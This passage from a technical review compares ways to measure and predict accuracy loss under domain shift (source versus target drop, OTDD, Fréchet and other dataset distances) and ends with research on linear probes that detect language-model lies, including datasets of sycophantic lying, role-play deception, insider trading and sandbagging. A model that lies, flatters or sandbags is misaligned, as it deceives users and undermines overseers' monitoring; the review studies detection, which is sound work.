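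Each of the two drops can be positive or negative, which gives four scenarios. The table shows examples, measured in points. Except for the A to C shift and the last row, they come from scores in the earlier sections.

| Source drop | Target drop | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The model loses accuracy, and training in the target domain would have helped | AI-text detector, PAN CLEF to COLING: 29.7 and 11.3 |
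| Positive | Negative | The target is harder, but the source was good training data for it | A to C: 15 and −5 |
| Negative | Positive | The target is easier, which hides a loss from mismatch | Entity recognition, tweets to news: −16 and 24 |
| Negative | Negative | The model loses nothing by either standard | Invented: SS 70, ST 85, TT 80, so −15 and −5 |

A negative source drop with a positive target drop is the easiest scenario to miss, because a study that reports only source drops would count it as a success. The AI-text detector trained on COLING narrowly fits this scenario. On PAN CLEF it scored 18.4 points below the detector trained there, even though its nearly equal scores on the two corpora look like perfect robustness. Measured by target drop, the detector with the more varied training data lost more from the change of corpus than the other one did.

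The in-domain difference changes sign when source and target swap places, so a pair's two source drops add up to the same total as its two target drops. For the detectors, 29.7 + 0 = 11.3 + 18.4. The average source drop therefore equals the average target drop in any study that covers every pair in both directions. Suh and Chang averaged the two directions for their user models, so source drops would have given them the same gaps. The choice of reference point matters when researchers compare the drops for single shifts or correlate them with something else.

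### The same divergence against two losses

Calderon and colleagues correlated both drops with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which had done well in the comparison by Kashyap and colleagues. These are the Spearman correlations for fine-tuned models on the classification tasks:

| Task | With source drop | With target drop |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Natural language inference | 0.02 | 0.16 |
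| Aspect-based sentiment | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Question answering | near 0 | near 0 |

On sentiment, the divergence seems to predict one loss weakly and the other fairly well, partly for a mathematical reason. A symmetric distance is the same in both directions of a pair, but the in-domain difference changes sign, for example from +10 to −10. Over a complete set of pairs these differences cancel, so their covariance with the distance is exactly zero. Since the source drop is the target drop plus the in-domain difference, the distance has the same covariance with both drops. Pearson correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations, so it is stronger for whichever drop varies less.

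If the sentiment figures were Pearson correlations, they would mean that source drops varied 1.7 times as much as target drops. They are rank correlations, so this holds only roughly. The divergence therefore has the same signal in both columns, and differences in difficulty add noise to the first. Symmetric distances also miss differences between the two directions of a pair. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (Chakraborty, 2026) found that these differences were large for many pairs of image datasets.

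The noise from difficulty was large. In five of the seven tasks, the in-domain difference had a correlation of between 0.86 and 0.98 with the source drop. Some correlation is expected, because the source drop is made up of the in-domain difference and the target drop. If these two parts were independent and varied equally, the correlation would be about 0.71. Still assuming independence, a correlation of 0.86 means that the in-domain difference has nearly three times the variance of the target drop, and 0.98 means that it has about 24 times the variance. On those five tasks, anyone who knew how hard each domain was could have ranked the source drops well without comparing any texts.

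The correlations also rest on less data than the 14,000 shifts suggest. That total counts each pair of domains once for every model, but each pair has only one distance, which is the same for all models.

### Small drops and prompted models

Calderon and colleagues saw a clear correlation with the divergence mainly where the drops were large. Random error explains much of this. Every score depends on which examples happen to be in the test set and on chance in training. If the true drops vary with standard deviation s and the error has standard deviation e, a distance that tracks the true drops perfectly will have an expected correlation with the measured drops of about

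s / √(s² + e²).

With an error of 1 point, this limit is 0.98 if the true drops vary by 5 points, 0.71 if they vary by 1 point and 0.29 if they vary by 0.3 points. A correlation near zero on a task with small drops is therefore weak evidence against a distance. The distance is still of little use on such a task, although a developer also has less need to forecast drops that are small.

Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, saw the same effect with other predictors. They ranked domains by estimated accuracy on two datasets, offensive tweets from 15 places in the United States and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories. Accuracy varied more across the tweet domains (standard deviation 2.8 points) than across the product categories (1.5 points), and the best method's average rank correlation was higher for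 tweets (0.635) than for reviews (0.392). When they widened the accuracy differences between domains by adding errors to the predictions, correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8.

For models prompted with a few examples, the correlation with the divergence nearly vanished. A few examples change a model much less than fine-tuning does. If the origin of the examples made no difference at all, ST would equal TT, the target drop would be zero and the source drop would consist entirely of the difference in difficulty, leaving no loss from the change of domain for a distance to predict. Prompted models in the study did lose accuracy on new domains. Fine-tuned models were better on their own domain, but prompted ones often beat them on others.

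A later study of company reports fits this account. In *What Transfers Under Source Shift?*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on sorting statements about climate risk into four categories. The statements came from two corpora, TCFD-CR, which is drawn from annual and sustainability reports, and TCFD-EX, which is drawn from short example disclosures. Without any examples, the models averaged an F1 of 0.585 on the reports and 0.643 on the short texts. They had received no task training on either corpus, so this gap doesn't measure mismatch between training and test data. Adding eight fixed, randomly chosen examples from the reports raised the scores by 2.9 points on the reports and 2.3 points on the short texts, so the examples helped almost as much on the corpus they didn't come from.

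The result changed when Li and colleagues picked, for each test text, the report examples with the most similar wording. The gain was 8.0 points on the reports and 0.5 points on the short texts. A prompted model can therefore depend heavily on its source domain if the method for choosing its examples does.

### Generation tasks

Scores for generation tasks are harder to compare between domains. Many of them measure overlap with a human-written reference text, so a domain with formulaic summaries will give higher scores than one with varied summaries. A source drop then reflects both a loss of quality and a change in how predictable the reference texts are. Only four of the seven tasks are classification, so at least one of the five in which difficulty dominated the source drop was a generation task.

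One way around this is to divide by the score of a model trained on the target domain. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) measures language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On YouTube text, a model trained on news had a perplexity of 244.6 and a model trained on YouTube text had 184.4. The ratio, 1.33, expresses the target drop as a proportion, so it can be compared between domains with very different perplexities. It doesn't use the news model's perplexity on news.

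### Reversing the direction

Few studies since have reported both drops, but some have published enough scores to calculate them. *VoxEmo* (2026) tests models that recognise emotions in speech on corpora including CREMA-D and IEMOCAP. The table below combines its scores for one fine-tuned model with those of Li and colleagues for fine-tuned models that also had the category definitions in the prompt. All figures are in F1 points.

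| Trained on | Tested on | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | IEMOCAP | 11.2 | 2.5 |
| IEMOCAP | CREMA-D | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| Climate reports | Short climate texts | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Short climate texts | Climate reports | 13.4 | 10.2 |

For the speech corpora, the move from CREMA-D to IEMOCAP looks worse by source drop, and the reverse move looks worse by target drop. For the climate texts, the reports are the harder test by both measures, but source drop exaggerates the difference between the directions. A classifier could tell the two climate corpora apart with 81.2% accuracy, which gives a proxy A-distance of 1.25. That one distance has to predict all four climate losses in the table.

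These figures are rough. The two speech corpora have different sets of emotion labels, which by itself affects F1. The climate figures average two models, and the short-text test had only 116 items.

They also show a weakness of the target drop, which depends on the quality of the target's training data. Li and colleagues adapted the models on 800 report texts but only 351 short ones. More short texts would probably have produced a better reference model and a target drop larger than 5.0. A reference model can also score too high if it has learned a shortcut that exists only in the target data, as the pneumonia classifier did with hospitals. The target drop then penalises a source model for not having learned that shortcut.

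How hard a domain is to classify is also a poor guide to its value as training data. *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (2026) trained models to recognise which language a speaker is using, under different kinds of noise. Recordings with wind were the hardest to classify, even for a model trained on them. But a model trained on wind scored 82.6% on another kind of noise, while a model trained on that noise scored 61.1% on wind. A source drop makes models trained on hard domains look robust because their scores start low, so a study of training sets needs to score the models on the same test.

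### Other reference points

The source drop remains common. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters by small flaws in their signals, reports that accuracy fell by an average of 0.387 across 30 combinations of dataset and model. Without models trained under the new conditions for comparison, it is unclear how much of that fall came from harder conditions.

In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) did use the target as the reference. They estimated mental workload from signals such as heart activity and eye movements during a memory test, a driving simulator and two video games. A model that had not seen the target domain in training scored 0.05 to 0.09 lower in AUROC than one that had on three of the four tasks, and 0.47 to 0.48 lower on driving. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the driving score was at most 0.53, which is close to guessing. Difficulty cannot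 explain this loss, because the reference model did well on the same data.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the source drop differently, into a part due to covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes, and a part due to outcome shift, where the same inputs have different outcomes. This split is useful for work with distances, because a distance between unlabelled datasets can detect only a change in inputs. But the covariate part still includes changes in how difficult the inputs are. Suppose that 10% of source texts and 40% of target texts are so ambiguous that any classifier gets half of them wrong, and that the classifier gets all the others right. Its error rises from 5% to 20% entirely through covariate shift, while the target drop is zero.

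A third option is the pretrained model's score on the same target test before any fine-tuning. *VoxEmo* reports this too. Fine-tuning on CREMA-D raised the score on IEMOCAP by 20.5 points, compared with 23.0 for fine-tuning on IEMOCAP itself. In the other direction, the gain was 7.4 points, compared with 21.7 for fine-tuning on CREMA-D itself. The same transfer is better whether measured by gain or by target drop, and calculating the gain requires no training data from the target. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses this reference point to test a predictor based on a model's internal features. The predictor's correlations with the changes in score after fine-tuning were between 0.60 and 0.90, depending on the model and the version of the predictor.

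### Choosing the loss to predict

The right loss depends on the decision the distance is meant to inform. A developer with one trained classifier and several possible places to use it has a fixed SS, so ranking the places by source drop is the same as ranking them by ST, the accuracy users will get. That forecast should include difficulty, because errors caused by difficulty hurt users as much as errors caused by mismatch. In the example of Calderon and colleagues, the model scores 75 on both B and C, so the developer has no reason to prefer either.

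A developer choosing between training sets for one target has a fixed TT instead, so the training set with the smallest target drop is the one with the highest ST. But the smallest source drop may belong to the training set that gave the lowest score on its own source domain. Developers face this choice when they ask whether varied training data helps.

Calculating the target drop requires labelled training and test sets from the target domain. A developer who had both could train on the target data directly, so the target drop is mainly a research tool. Researchers without target training data can still remove the effect of target difficulty by correlating distance with ST separately for each target. For models of the same type, TT is constant within a target, so this gives the same correlation as the target drop with the sign reversed.

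A practitioner with no target labels cannot calculate either drop. A distance that predicts the target drop does not give them an accuracy forecast, because ST = TT − TD and TT is unknown. Fitting the distance to source drops on other labelled domains, as Elsahar and Gallé did, avoids this problem but assumes that the new domain is about as hard as those were.

An alternative is to estimate mistakes directly. Rammouz and colleagues used a second model to predict which texts the classifier would get wrong, then counted the predicted mistakes in each new domain. This count can reflect a domain's difficulty as well as its mismatch with the training data, but the results depended heavily on the choice of second model. Google's language model Gemma-3-12B ranked the tweet domains best, with an average correlation of 0.635, but its average on the product categories was −0.015.

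## Distances between image, radio and tissue datasets

Studies of text are limited to the few labelled datasets that exist for each task, but image researchers can make thousands of test sets by editing labelled pictures. An early test of dataset distance outside language used this method.

### Thousands of artificial test sets

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, wanted to predict a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled images. They trained one classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and another on photographs of 12 kinds of object from the COCO collection. They used held-out images to make 3,000 artificial test sets of digits and 1,600 of objects. For each set, they pasted the digits or objects onto a patch of a random photograph and applied three of six edits, such as rotation or a change in brightness. The original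 labels still applied, so they could calculate the accuracy on every set.

Deng and Zheng also measured the Fréchet distance from the training data to each set, using the classifier's internal features as embeddings. The Spearman correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both digits and objects. They then fitted a straight line to the artificial sets and used it to predict accuracy on five real datasets. They made a second set of predictions with a neural network that took the distance, the means and a summary of the covariances as inputs.

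| Real test set | Actual accuracy (%) | Line fitted to distance | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal (objects) | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |
| Caltech (objects) | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |

The line predicts lower accuracy for datasets farther from COCO, so its predictions show how far away each dataset was. Of the three object datasets, Pascal was the nearest, followed by ImageNet and then Caltech. Accuracy rose in the same order, so it was higher on the more distant datasets, whereas results on the artificial sets had suggested it would be lower.

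Three datasets are too few to establish a trend, but the Caltech result has a clear explanation. Its photographs show a prominent object on a simple background, which makes them unlike COCO but easy to classify. In the artificial sets, every version contained the same objects, and the edits that moved a set further from the training data usually also made its objects harder to recognise. Distance and difficulty therefore rose together, which need not happen in real data.

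The neural network did better on Caltech. Deng and Zheng suggest that the classifier may also have scored well on some artificial sets with simple backgrounds, so the network learned to disregard a large distance in such cases. A follow-up, *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021), also trained its predictor on artificial sets. Its typical error was as low as 1.28 points on other artificial sets but always above 7 points on a collection of real ones.

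### The fall in a classifier's confidence

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) compares dataset distances with a simpler predictor, the difference of confidences (DoC). A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its answer. DoC is the average confidence on the original test set minus the average on the new images.

Suppose a classifier has 76% accuracy and 85% average confidence on its own test set, and its average confidence falls to 65% on new photographs. Using the new confidence as the forecast of accuracy on those photographs gives 65%. Subtracting the 20-point fall from the test accuracy gives 56%, which allows for the classifier's overconfidence. Elsahar and Gallé had used a similar measure of falling confidence for text.

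Guillory and colleagues tested 12 networks trained on ImageNet. For DoC and for each distance, they fitted a line that turned the measure into a loss of accuracy. They fitted these lines on artificial changes to the images, such as blur, and tested them on natural shifts: newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. They kept similar shifts together, so that no close relative of a test set helped to fit the line. These are the average errors, in points of accuracy:

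| Predictor | Natural shifts | Other artificial shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no loss | 23 | 33 | 87 |
| Average confidence on the new images | 9.2 | 7.6 | 47.6 |
| Fréchet distance | above 9.2 | 3.9 | above 47.6 |
| DoC | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.9 |

On other artificial shifts, the Fréchet distance was as good as DoC. On natural shifts, every dataset distance did worse than average confidence, which needs no fitting. Maximum mean discrepancy came closest, with an error of 10 points, while the proxy A-distance (PAD) was hardly better than assuming no loss. A study that used only artificial test sets would have missed the Fréchet distance's poor results on natural shifts.

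ImageNet-A consists of real photographs collected because an ImageNet classifier misclassified them. DoC's accuracy predictions were off by 38.9 points on this dataset, because classifiers often give its images wrong labels with high confidence. Fitting the line on natural shifts instead reduced the error to 29.3 points.

Later work has mostly refined the use of confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) replaces average confidence with a threshold, chosen so that the share of original examples above it equals the classifier's known accuracy on them. The predicted accuracy on new data is the share of new examples above that threshold. In tests on new subpopulations of the same classes, this method beat DoC even when DoC had a fitted line. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) corrects confidence separately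 for each predicted class, so that common classes do not distort the correction for rare ones.

All these methods require a trained classifier. A distance between datasets could be useful earlier, when a developer is choosing what to train on. The training data has labels, but the Fréchet distance doesn't use them.

### Optimal transport with labels

*Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, 2020) introduced the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD), the best-known distance that uses labels. OTDD builds on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into another. For single numbers, sorting both sets and matching them in order gives this distance, so the distance between {0, 1} and {0, 4} is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5.

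The calculation begins with the labels. There is no obvious distance between "dog" in one dataset and "car" in another, so OTDD represents each label by the features of the examples that carry it. The distance between two labels is the Wasserstein distance W between those two groups of features. The cost of matching example x with label y to example x′ with label y′ then combines the two parts:

d = (‖x − x′‖ᵖ + W(y, y′)ᵖ)^(1/p).

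With p = 1, the distance between two examples is the distance between their features plus the distance between their labels. The last step is a transport problem, in which OTDD is the smallest average distance over all the ways of moving the examples of one dataset onto those of the other.

In an invented example, dataset A has two classes and one feature. Class 1 has the values 0 and 1, and class 2 has 4 and 5. Dataset B has the same four values, but class 1 has 0 and 4, and class 2 has 1 and 5. Each class in A is 1.5 from the same class in B and 2.5 from the other class. The transport plan with the smallest total distance leaves every value where it is. The values 0 and 5 keep their class and add 1.5 each, while 1 and 4 change class and add 2.5 each, so OTDD is (1.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 1.5)/4 = 2.

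The table adds three other versions of B and shows how accurately a classifier trained on A labels each one. This classifier puts everything below 2.5 in class 1.

| Dataset B | Distance between features alone | OTDD | Accuracy of A's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to A | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Every value 1 higher | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Same values, classes mixed as above | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| Same values, class names swapped | 0 | 0 | 0% |

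OTDD detects the mixed classes, which the features alone cannot reveal. But it gives the same distance to a harmless shift, and its distance is zero when class names are swapped, because it never compares names. It was designed this way so that it can compare datasets with entirely different classes, such as digits and clothes. This suits a model that will be trained further on the new data and can relearn which name goes with which group, but not a classifier that is used unchanged.

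Alvarez-Melis and Fusi tested the distance on classifiers that are trained further on the new data. They used five datasets of small images: three of handwritten digits or letters, one of Japanese characters and one of clothing. They trained a network on one dataset, retrained its upper layers on another, and compared its error with that of a network trained only on the second. The dataset closest to the MNIST digits was a set of handwritten letters, not the other set of digits, and the letters were also the best starting point for MNIST. The distance correlated strongly with the difference in error on these images and on seven text datasets, although the five image datasets give only ten different distances.

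Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later found weaker correlations in *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*, which introduced a faster version of OTDD. The faster version projects each labelled example onto random lines, where transport needs only sorting. On digit and letter datasets, the Spearman correlation with the loss after further training was about 0.40 for both OTDD and the faster version. On text, the Pearson correlation was 0.48 for both, so each distance explained 23% of the variation. In a third test, they made altered versions of one image collection and used each to train a classifier for another. The Spearman correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.70 for OTDD and −0.74 for the faster version.

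### Twenty areas of a simulated campus

For radio signals, Morais, Alikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Wireless Dataset Similarity*, compared distances with and without labels on classifiers that received no further training. For each task, they trained a model on each of K datasets and tested it on all K, which gave a K × K table of losses. They then made a matching table for each distance and judged the distance by how strongly its K² entries correlated with the losses.

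Each of the 20 datasets covered one area of a simulated university campus in Arizona. For each position in an area, the simulation calculates how a radio signal changes between a base station and a phone. The first task, which involves no classification, was to compress this information into 32 numbers and reconstruct it. The second was to decide whether the phone has a clear line of sight to the base station, and the third was to choose which of 32 radio beams would reach the phone most strongly.

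On the raw data for the compression task, PAD had the highest correlation, 0.64, followed by the energy distance, which compares average distances within and between datasets, at 0.55 and the Wasserstein distance at 0.52. Two versions of maximum mean discrepancy had correlations slightly below zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which did well on text, reached 0.14. Morais and colleagues suggest that its fixed maximum is a problem, since two datasets with no overlap get the same value however far apart they are.

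Correlations were mostly higher after UMAP, a method that gives each example a position on a two-dimensional map and tries to keep similar examples close together:

| Distance on the UMAP map | Compression | Line of sight | Beam choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the averages of the two datasets | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Wasserstein | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| PAD | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
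| Label-aware, Euclidean | – | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Label-aware, Wasserstein | – | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The label-aware distances compare the examples of each class in one dataset with those of the same class in the other, then average over the classes. If a class is missing from one dataset, they add a penalty of half the largest distance between any two examples of that class in the whole collection. Unlike OTDD, they match classes by name. In the toy case, taking the Wasserstein distance class by class gives 0 for the identical dataset, 1 for the shifted one, 1.5 for the mixed classes and 4 for the swapped names. With these distances, a dataset with lower accuracy is never closer than one with higher accuracy.

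Labels therefore helped a great deal with line of sight and hardly at all with beam choice. The benefit also depended on the representation. On the raw data, the Euclidean distance reached 0.75 with labels and 0.07 without them for beam choice, but 0.18 with labels and 0.43 without them for line of sight.

There are reasons to treat the correlations with caution. The lists have 400 entries, but 20 compare an area with itself, where there is no loss by definition, and the other 380 contain only 190 different distances. The areas also lie next to each other on one map, and radio conditions tend to change gradually with position. Guillot and Rousset found that the Mantel test gives far too many false positives for data of this kind. The comparison does not include the distance in metres between areas, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate measures add to it. The reference point for the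 loss is also unclear, since Morais and colleagues describe it in one place as the score of a model trained in the target area and in another as the model's score in its own area.

### Choosing a distance on the pairs that test it

The wireless study's definition of a good distance is also circular. For the compression task alone, it reports 84 correlations from combinations of distance and representation, and the best is the highest of these on the same pairs of areas, so it is partly due to luck. If 84 independent distances were all useless, and their correlations varied by chance around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest would still be expected to be about 0.5. Chance variation of that size cannot produce a correlation of 0.9, but it can easily change which of several good distances ranks first.

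A distance measure that works best in one setting can do worse in another. In the study, the distance between averages on the UMAP map was the best choice for compression, at 0.86, but it reached only 0.47 for line of sight.

A fair test would choose the distance measure on one group of areas and report its correlation on another. The split has to be by area rather than by pair, because pairs that share an area are not independent. With ten areas in each group, there are 90 ordered pairs for choosing and 90 for testing, and the 200 pairs that cross the groups are left out. The representation should also be fitted on the first group only. Morais and colleagues fitted UMAP to all 20 areas together, and their highest correlations, up to 0.94, came from the internal features of a compression model trained on all 20. Testing on a second campus would be better, since areas from one simulation share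 the same base station and building style.

### Tissue slides from three scanners

Hospitals scan tissue slides with different machines, and the colours and sharpness of the images vary. Zhang, Zhang and Song (2026), in *Cross-Fusion Distance*, designed a distance for such differences that uses no labels. It pools the embeddings of the two datasets and asks how much of the total variance lies within the datasets:

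CFD = −log(variance within the datasets / variance of the pooled data).

If two equally large datasets of single numbers each have a variance of 1 and their means are 2 apart, each mean is 1 away from the pooled mean. The pooled variance is then 1 + 1 = 2, and CFD is −log(½) = 0.69. Multiplying all the numbers by ten does not change CFD, but it makes the Wasserstein distance ten times larger. CFD is zero whenever the two means are equal, even if the datasets differ in other ways.

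To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues randomly split the slides from one source in half, so the true distance between the halves was zero, and divided the measured distance between the halves by the distance between two sources. The ratio was between 0.001 and 0.003 for CFD, about 0.05 to 0.07 for maximum mean discrepancy and 0.27 to 0.57 for the Wasserstein distance. The comparison favours CFD because, for small differences, CFD grows with the square of the gap between the means. Squaring any distance would turn a ratio of 0.05 into 0.0025 without changing its rankings.

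The test of performance used MIDOG, a collection of slides for detecting dividing cells. It compared one Aperio scanner with each of two Hamamatsu scanners. The loss was a relative source drop, (M_A − M_B)/M_A, where M_A is the score on the classifier's own dataset and M_B the score on the other. A fall in F1 from 0.60 to 0.45 is thus a loss of 25%. Zhang and colleagues computed distances and losses for unaltered images and for three methods of making the colours more alike, and averaged each over the two pairs of scanners:

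| Colour correction | CFD | Wasserstein | Hausdorff | F1 on the other scanner | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.428 | 36.9 | 37.9 | 0.369 | 34.7% |
| Macenko | 0.224 | 30.9 | 23.1 | 0.482 | 12.0% |
| StainFuser | 0.046 | 20.2 | 32.5 | 0.439 | 14.6% |
| LMC | 0.025 | 13.0 | 18.6 | 0.626 | 7.3% |

They report a correlation of 0.89 between CFD and the loss, compared with 0.81 for maximum mean discrepancy, 0.74 for the Wasserstein distance and 0.70 for the Hausdorff distance, which depends on the most isolated point in either dataset. Each correlation is calculated from the four rows of the table, which cover only two pairs of scanners with one scanner in common.

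Most of the correlation comes from the uncorrected images; without them, the correlation for CFD over the other three rows is about 0.26. The paper states that F1 rises steadily from one correction method to the next and that CFD ranks the methods correctly, but neither claim holds for Macenko and StainFuser. StainFuser brought the scanners much closer together than Macenko did, yet its loss was larger and its F1 lower. CFD, maximum mean discrepancy and the Wasserstein distance all rank the four rows in the same order, which has a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with the loss. A random ordering of four items would do at least that well one time in six. Of the five distances in the study, only the Hausdorff distance ranks all four losses correctly, although its reported correlation is lower.

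### Trained classifiers as the yardstick

If a distance should reflect how well classifiers transfer, one can measure it by training them. Sun, Zhang and Watkins (2026), in *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning*, do this with a score that first appeared in October 2025. They train a classifier on each dataset and test it on the other. Let e(s→t) be the error on dataset t of the classifier trained on s, and e(t) the error on t of a classifier trained there. The cross-learning score is

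CLS = ½[e(s→t) − e(t)] + ½[e(t→s) − e(s)].

This is the average of the two target drops, which equals the average of the two source drops. Suh and Chang's transfer gap has the same form but uses a language model's loss instead of the error rate. Since the result depends on the type of classifier, Sun and colleagues combine several types and give more weight to those that do better within each dataset.

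In a simple case, the score measures the angle between the lines that separate the classes in the two datasets. Both datasets have the same round cloud of points, and in each a straight line through the centre separates the classes without error. If one line is turned by an angle θ relative to the other, the two classifiers disagree on a share θ/180° of the points, and this share is the score. A quarter turn therefore gives 0.5, and a half turn gives 1 because it swaps the classes.

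Sun and colleagues checked the score on seven kinds of simulated data, where they could set how similar the two tasks were. Its ranking matched the true similarity perfectly in all seven. The Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance, which used only the features, had a rank correlation of zero in five, because the features stayed the same while the rule that assigns labels changed. OTDD's rank correlation was almost perfect on two kinds of data but between 0.04 and 0.16 on three others. Swapped classes may explain these low values. As the line between the classes turns from 0° to 180°, OTDD should rise and then fall back to zero, which gives a rank correlation near zero over the whole range.

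The perfect result for the cross-learning score is partly expected, because the simulations varied how far the two labelling rules agreed, and the score measures the errors that disagreement causes. The score cannot forecast the performance gap, because it already contains the gap and needs labels from both datasets. It can, however, forecast whether adding one dataset to the other will help. When Sun and colleagues merged the two simulated datasets and trained a single classifier on both, merging reduced the error less as the score rose, and at high scores it increased the error.

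## Probes for truthfulness: a distance between classifiers instead of datasets

The cross-learning score compares two datasets through the errors of classifiers trained on them. If the classifiers are linear, a researcher can also compare their weights. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) did this with probes that detect false statements and lies by language models. They found a comparison of weights that tracks almost exactly how well a probe trained on one dataset does on another.

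A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes these activations as input. To build a lie detector, researchers run true and false statements through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weight for each number. The probe's score for a new statement is the weighted sum of its activations. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and statements whose activations lie further in that direction get higher scores.

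Probes could be useful for monitoring because a model's text does not always reveal that it is lying. But training a probe requires labelled lies, and the easiest way to get them is to write false statements or instruct a model to deceive. The lies a monitor has to catch may be quite different, so a probe is useful only if it transfers to them.

### Ten datasets of truths and lies

Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five types. Definitional statements are true or false by the meaning of their words, empirical ones by facts about the world, and logical ones by inference. Fictional statements concern invented worlds (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor), and ethical ones concern right and wrong acts. They collected 4,000 ethical statements and about 1,200 of each other type.

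They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They labelled a switch to the expert's answer as a lie and an unchanged answer as honest. For expectation-inverted lying, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user then expects falsehoods, they labelled true statements as lies. Three more datasets from earlier work contain a model's own replies in role-play, in a simulated case of insider trading, and in sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

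In the main experiment, Ying and colleagues used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to train a probe on each of ten datasets, and tested each probe on all ten. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset, and the probes for the five types of truth also did well on one another's datasets. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, those five probes scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types, so it usually ranked true and false statements the wrong way round. A single probe trained on all ten datasets did about as well on each as the best separate probe.

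The transfer scores between the five types are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the layer and the kind of probe by their average transfer on those same types. The in-distribution scores were all close to 1, so the source drop and the target drop are nearly equal here.

Part of the failure on expectation-inverted lying comes from the labels. A probe that detected literal truth perfectly would score 0 on this dataset, which labels true statements as lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instead count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, whatever role the prompt assigns. Under that rule, the true statements in this dataset would be honest. The λ term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound accounts for label conflicts like this one.

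### A cosine weighted by the test data

The usual way to compare two probes is the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Ying and colleagues used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead. For probes with weights u and v, and test activations with covariance Σ, it is

c = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv)).

Without Σ, this is the ordinary cosine. With Σ, it is the correlation between the scores the two probes give to the test examples. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But the second number is always so small that both probes give almost the same scores, and their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.998.

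Real activations are a more extreme case. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but in these datasets they varied along fewer than 200 directions. The ordinary cosine between two probes also counts all the other directions, including those in which the probes differ only by noise.

For each pair of datasets, the researchers computed the cosine between the probes trained on the two datasets, using the second dataset's covariance. This cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across all pairs, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Unlike the Fréchet distance, the covariance-based cosine can change when the training and test datasets are swapped, because each test set has its own covariance.

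The result also held in a follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), which repeated the test at other layers, on two smaller models, and on datasets for gender classification and general language tasks. R² for the Mahalanobis cosine was between 0.935 and 0.994 in all eight settings, while R² for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06.

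### Why the relation is nearly a straight line

The follow-up also has a proof, which starts from how well a probe separates the two classes. Suppose that the target dataset has equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, that the two classes have the same covariance C, and that their average activations differ by δ. A probe with weights w then has the separation

s = wᵀδ / √(wᵀCw),

which is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, in units of the standard deviation within a class. The best possible linear probe has weights v = C⁻¹δ, and its separation is z = √(δᵀC⁻¹δ).

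Now put C in place of Σ in the cosine of w and v. Since Cv = δ, the numerator wᵀCv equals wᵀδ, and √(vᵀCv) equals z. The cosine is therefore s/z, which gives

s = z × cosine.

A probe's separation s on the target is the best probe's separation multiplied by the cosine between the two probes. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, the difference between a random deceptive score and a random honest one is also normal, with mean s and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x.

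This version still depends on z. With a cosine of 0.5, the AUROC is 0.92 if z is 4 and 0.76 if z is 2. Using the full covariance of the target data, Σ = C + ¼δδᵀ, largely removes that dependence. The cosine becomes

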